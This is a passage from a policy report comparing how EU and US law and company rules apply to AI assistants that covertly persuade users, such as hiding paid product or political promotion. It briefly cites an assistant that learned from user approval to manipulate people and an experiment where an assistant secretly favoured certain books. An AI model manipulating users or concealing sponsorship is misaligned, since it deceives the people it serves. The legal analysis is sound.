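According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even if a company did not intend to manipulate people, although the word "purposefully" suggests that intention is required. The ban could therefore cover an assistant that learned from users' approval to manipulate them, as the simulated therapist in an earlier experiment did.

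Personalisation alone doesn't break the ban. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* summarises the European Commission's guidelines on it. Under them, advertising that uses AI to fit people's preferences is not inherently manipulative if it complies with the AI Act and with data protection and consumer law.

The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The Commission's AI Office has enforced it since 2 August 2026 for assistants whose provider also makes the underlying model, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) explains. That covers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. National authorities enforce it for most other systems, including those a small company or a fraudster builds on somebody else's model. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of annual global turnover, according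 to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

A package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus has delayed other parts of the Act but not this ban. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the rules for "high-risk" systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The Act classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, so the delay applies to them too.

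Since August, chatbots must also tell users that they are dealing with AI. This does little to prevent covert persuasion, because the rule doesn't require an assistant to disclose who is paying for its advice. The participants in the e-book experiment knew they were talking to an AI, but most didn't notice that it was favouring certain books.

### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services according to their type and size. Its strictest tier is for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot that the European Commission placed in this tier (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). ChatGPT's search function alone had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI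 and the EU*).

The Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine, which limits the rules that apply to it. In the final text of the Act, published by the Council of the EU, the articles on manipulative design and advertising labels apply to "online platforms", meaning services that spread their users' content to the public.

| What the DSA requires | Services covered | Does it apply to ChatGPT? |
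|---|---|---|
| No interface design that deceives or manipulates users | Online platforms | Not as a search engine |
| A label on each advertisement, with its sponsor and the main reasons the user sees it | Online platforms | Not as a search engine |
| No advertisements chosen by profiling people's health, politics or other sensitive data | Online platforms | Not as a search engine |
| A recommendation option that doesn't use profiling | Very large platforms and search engines | From January 2027, if its answers count as recommendations |
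| A public archive of advertisements | Very large platforms and search engines | From January 2027 |
| Assessment and reduction of risks to elections, health and basic rights | Very large platforms and search engines | From January 2027 |

The stricter duties start in January, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, so they don't yet apply in December 2026. The Commission and the Irish media regulator will supervise OpenAI together.

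Six months before the decision, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argued in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is both a search engine and a platform. It searches the web, but it also stores what users type and offers "custom GPTs", versions of the assistant that users set up and can share. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" too, but designated it only as a search engine. If regulators or courts accepted that part of ChatGPT is a platform, the first three rules in the table could apply to that part.

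It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Many conversations involve no web search, and Vermeulen and Lemoine compare the case to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messages. They think the chat function may still count as a "related system", in which case OpenAI would have to assess its risks. The question matters because the kind of covert persuasion Velez and colleagues tested does not require a web search.

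Because Grok is part of X, the Commission can examine it under the platform rules. Help Net Security reports that the Commission opened an investigation into X in January 2026 over sexualised images made with Grok, but that case is not about persuasion.

The designation could also help with auditing. From January, approved researchers can request data from OpenAI to study risks such as those to elections. Any researcher who meets the Act's conditions can also collect publicly visible data. An assistant's memories of its users aren't publicly visible, so it may still be difficult to test assistants on realistic profiles.

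### Limits on using a profile

The GDPR applies to every assistant that handles the personal data of people in the EU, whatever its size. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their interests or behaviour. A company needs a legal basis for this, such as consent, and must stop using a person's data for direct marketing if they object. The company also generally needs explicit consent to use data about health, religion or political opinions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this protection extends to data that reveal these things indirectly. A political leaning inferred from chats about music or religion would therefore probably be protected.

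The GDPR also gives people some protection against fully automated decisions, but only those with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. Recommending a vacuum cleaner almost certainly doesn't count. National data protection authorities enforce the law and can fine companies up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

A stricter law, Regulation 2024/900, covers political advertising and has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It requires each political advertisement to carry a label with the sponsor's name and whether the advertisement was targeted. Advertisers may use personal data for targeting only if they collected it from the person concerned and have that person's explicit consent to use it for political advertising. They may not use profiles built on sensitive data at all. Data protection and other national authorities enforce the law, and fines can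 reach 6% of annual income or turnover.

The regulation defines political advertising broadly enough to include some messages in an assistant's answers. It covers messages for a party or candidate, and messages from anyone else that are designed to influence a vote or a law. Such messages are normally paid for, but the definition also includes a company's in-house activities. The regulation could therefore apply to an AI company that used its own assistant to promote a universal basic income bill, though nobody has tested this in court.

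### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

EU consumer law already bans hidden advertising. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a trader misleads consumers if it hides the commercial purpose of a message and this is likely to affect what they buy. The directive's blacklist also includes boosting search results for payment without disclosing it. These rules apply to AI assistants too, and national consumer authorities and courts enforce them.

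On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed to replace the directive with a Digital Fairness Act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) sets out the main changes. Article 10 would ban any trader's online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, which would close the gap the DSA leaves for services other than platforms. Article 12 would also extend the ban on advertising based on sensitive data beyond platforms. The Commission could investigate some large cross-border cases itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

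Whether the rules would cover assistants depends largely on what counts as an interface. A button that hides the "cancel" option clearly does, but it is less clear whether the wording of an answer does. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, list protection against AI agents among the questions they have yet to examine. They welcome a clarification that continuing to use a service counts as a consumer decision. With that clarification, the rules could cover an assistant that manipulates people into staying in a conversation, even if they buy nothing.

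The preferred option in the Commission's own impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but Article 12 of the published proposal doesn't contain it. An advertiser who inferred that a user was lonely or short of money would break Article 12 only if the inference involved sensitive data or the user was a minor, although other rules might apply.

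The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after the law enters into force.

### The United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the ban on manipulative AI. The main general rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

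The test for deception suits hidden advertising because it doesn't require proof of significant harm. The FTC explained in a 2015 policy statement that an advertisement that looks like independent content can be deceptive even when every claim about the product is true. However, the agency usually can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5. It typically obtains an order, and can seek fines if the company breaks it.

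The FTC's current inquiries are mostly about problems other than manipulation. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how they make money from users' engagement. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The reported subjects do not include paid recommendations or political persuasion.

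Some states have more specific rules. Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to deceive people into thinking it is human in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A bot complies if it discloses that it is a bot, so the law doesn't affect an assistant that everybody knows is an AI.

Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots addresses personalised advertising much more directly. If such a chatbot recommends a product in conversation, it must identify the advertisement and disclose any sponsor. The company may not use what the person has typed to choose the product or tailor the advertisement, unless it is advertising the chatbot itself. But the law covers only chatbots that offer something like therapy, not general assistants that people also use for emotional support.

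Political persuasion has much stronger protection in the United States, because the First Amendment limits what the government can restrict. Courts have not settled how far the amendment protects AI-generated text. A July 2025 executive order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of political neutrality, but it doesn't restrict what companies offer the public.

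### What companies forbid and measure

Companies' own rules cover some of what the law leaves out, but companies can change them at will. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid using its models for political campaigning, lobbying or election interference. Anthropic had a similarly broad ban until September 2025, when it narrowed the ban to uses that deceive voters, disrupt democratic processes or target voters and campaigns, because the old rule had also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing.

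These policies bind customers, while other documents describe how the models themselves should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids a model to steer users towards an agenda of its own. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should normally keep its opinions on divisive political issues to itself, and that a business building on Claude may not have it manipulate users against their own interests. Outsiders can judge a model's answers against these commitments. But the commitments can't prevent someone from changing a system prompt in breach of company policy, as xAI said had happened with Grok.

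Developers also publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for before releasing a model. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the framework's threshold for this if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way likely to cause severe harm on a large scale. The company judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold.

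OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk. OpenAI dropped the category in the April 2025 version, saying that persuasion needs a different kind of response. It said it would deal with the risk through the Model Spec, its ban on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

The framework now concentrates on severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is hard to say how persuasive a model would have to be to cause such harm. But the decision removed a reason to measure persuasiveness before release, while experiments were finding that newer models persuade better. In Europe, the AI Act partly reverses the decision by requiring makers of the most advanced models to address harmful manipulation as one of several large-scale risks, as EUbusiness notes.

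### One recommendation under each rule

Suppose a user in Dublin or Denver asks an assistant which vacuum cleaner to buy, and the manufacturer of one model has paid for favourable treatment. The assistant praises that model truthfully and mentions its quiet motor because it remembers that the user has a baby, but it doesn't disclose the payment.

Under the AI Act, concealing the payment might count as a deceptive technique, and the user might well have bought something else had they known about it. But paying a little too much for a decent vacuum cleaner is hardly the significant harm the ban requires, so the ban probably doesn't apply. European consumer law and Section 5 in the United States do apply, even if the praise is true, because the company has hidden a commercial purpose. If the company had also promised to keep advertising out of its answers, as OpenAI has, breaking that promise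 could be a second deception.

In Dublin, the company also needed a legal basis under the GDPR for using the detail about the baby in marketing, and it may not have had one. In Denver, no general federal law requires one. Telling the user about the payment would solve the consumer law problem in both cities, but not the data protection problem in Dublin.

Now suppose a political party has paid, and the assistant truthfully praises the party's childcare policy to the same user shortly before an election.

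| Rule | Paid praise for a vacuum cleaner | Paid praise for a party |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act ban on manipulation | Probably not broken, because the harm is small | Uncertain, because the harm is hard to define |
| EU consumer law | Broken | Generally doesn't apply, because nobody is selling anything |
| GDPR | The company needs a legal basis to use the detail about the baby | The same, and explicit consent if it uses the person's politics |
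| EU political advertising regulation | Doesn't apply | Broken, because there is no label and no consent to targeting |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Broken | Generally doesn't apply, unless the company misled customers about its product |
| US election law | Doesn't apply | Usually requires a notice saying who paid |

The change makes the European rules stricter and the American ones looser. In Europe, the party would need the user's explicit agreement before using the detail about the baby. In the United States, a notice naming the party would usually be enough, even if the message was closely tailored to the user.

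The gap is wider when an AI company promotes a policy it favours without being paid to. American election law requires a notice mainly for paid advertising and campaign messages, so it would probably not apply to an assistant that argued for basic income in general. The EU regulation might apply if the company was trying to influence a particular law or vote.

### Why enforcement may be difficult

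The AI Act's harm threshold is easier to apply to fraud than to political influence. If an assistant manipulates someone into losing their savings, the harm is plain. But the campaign in the eight-week trial had a tiny average effect, and after a campaign like that, no regulator could identify a particular person whose mind had changed, let alone show that the change harmed them. The ban also covers harm to groups, but the Act gives no method for adding up many tiny effects.

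It would be easier to prove what a company told its assistant to do than to prove how the assistant affected users' opinions, because a system prompt that orders covert persuasion is much better evidence than a statistical analysis of those opinions. The AI Office can request technical documents from developers of general-purpose models and has opened a channel for whistleblowers. This approach works against a company with employees and records in Europe, but much less well against an anonymous fraudster.

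Another objection is that many of these laws rely on disclosure, which did little to protect people in the e-book experiment. Labels also let competitors, journalists and regulators see who is paying, a benefit the experiment didn't measure. There is better evidence that warning users that an AI may be arguing for one side makes them harder to persuade, but none of the disclosure rules described here requires such a warning.

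Like controls on memory, rules on profiling protect people's privacy more clearly than they protect them from persuasion.

A broader ban on manipulation would avoid some of these problems but could also forbid good advice. It could apply to an assistant that urges someone to see a doctor, or appeals to their love for their children to help them stop smoking, because the assistant is trying to change their behaviour through emotion. It could also prevent an assistant from giving a personalised answer to a voter who asks which party fits their views. Anthropic's experience with its own policy shows that a broad rule can easily prohibit legitimate work, and a legal ban would be harder to correct than a company policy.

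Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission that Europe needs no new law because existing rules already cover these harms, according to Goutbeek's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech* (2025). Lawyers at the firm A&L Goodbody called the planned changes possibly "duplicative" before the draft appeared, as the Law Society of Ireland's *ALG questions need for fresh EU digital law* (2026) reports. This argument is largely right about hidden payments, which consumer law already forbids. It is less convincing about manipulative design, because the DSA's explicit ban covers platforms but not an assistant that the Commission treats as a search engine.
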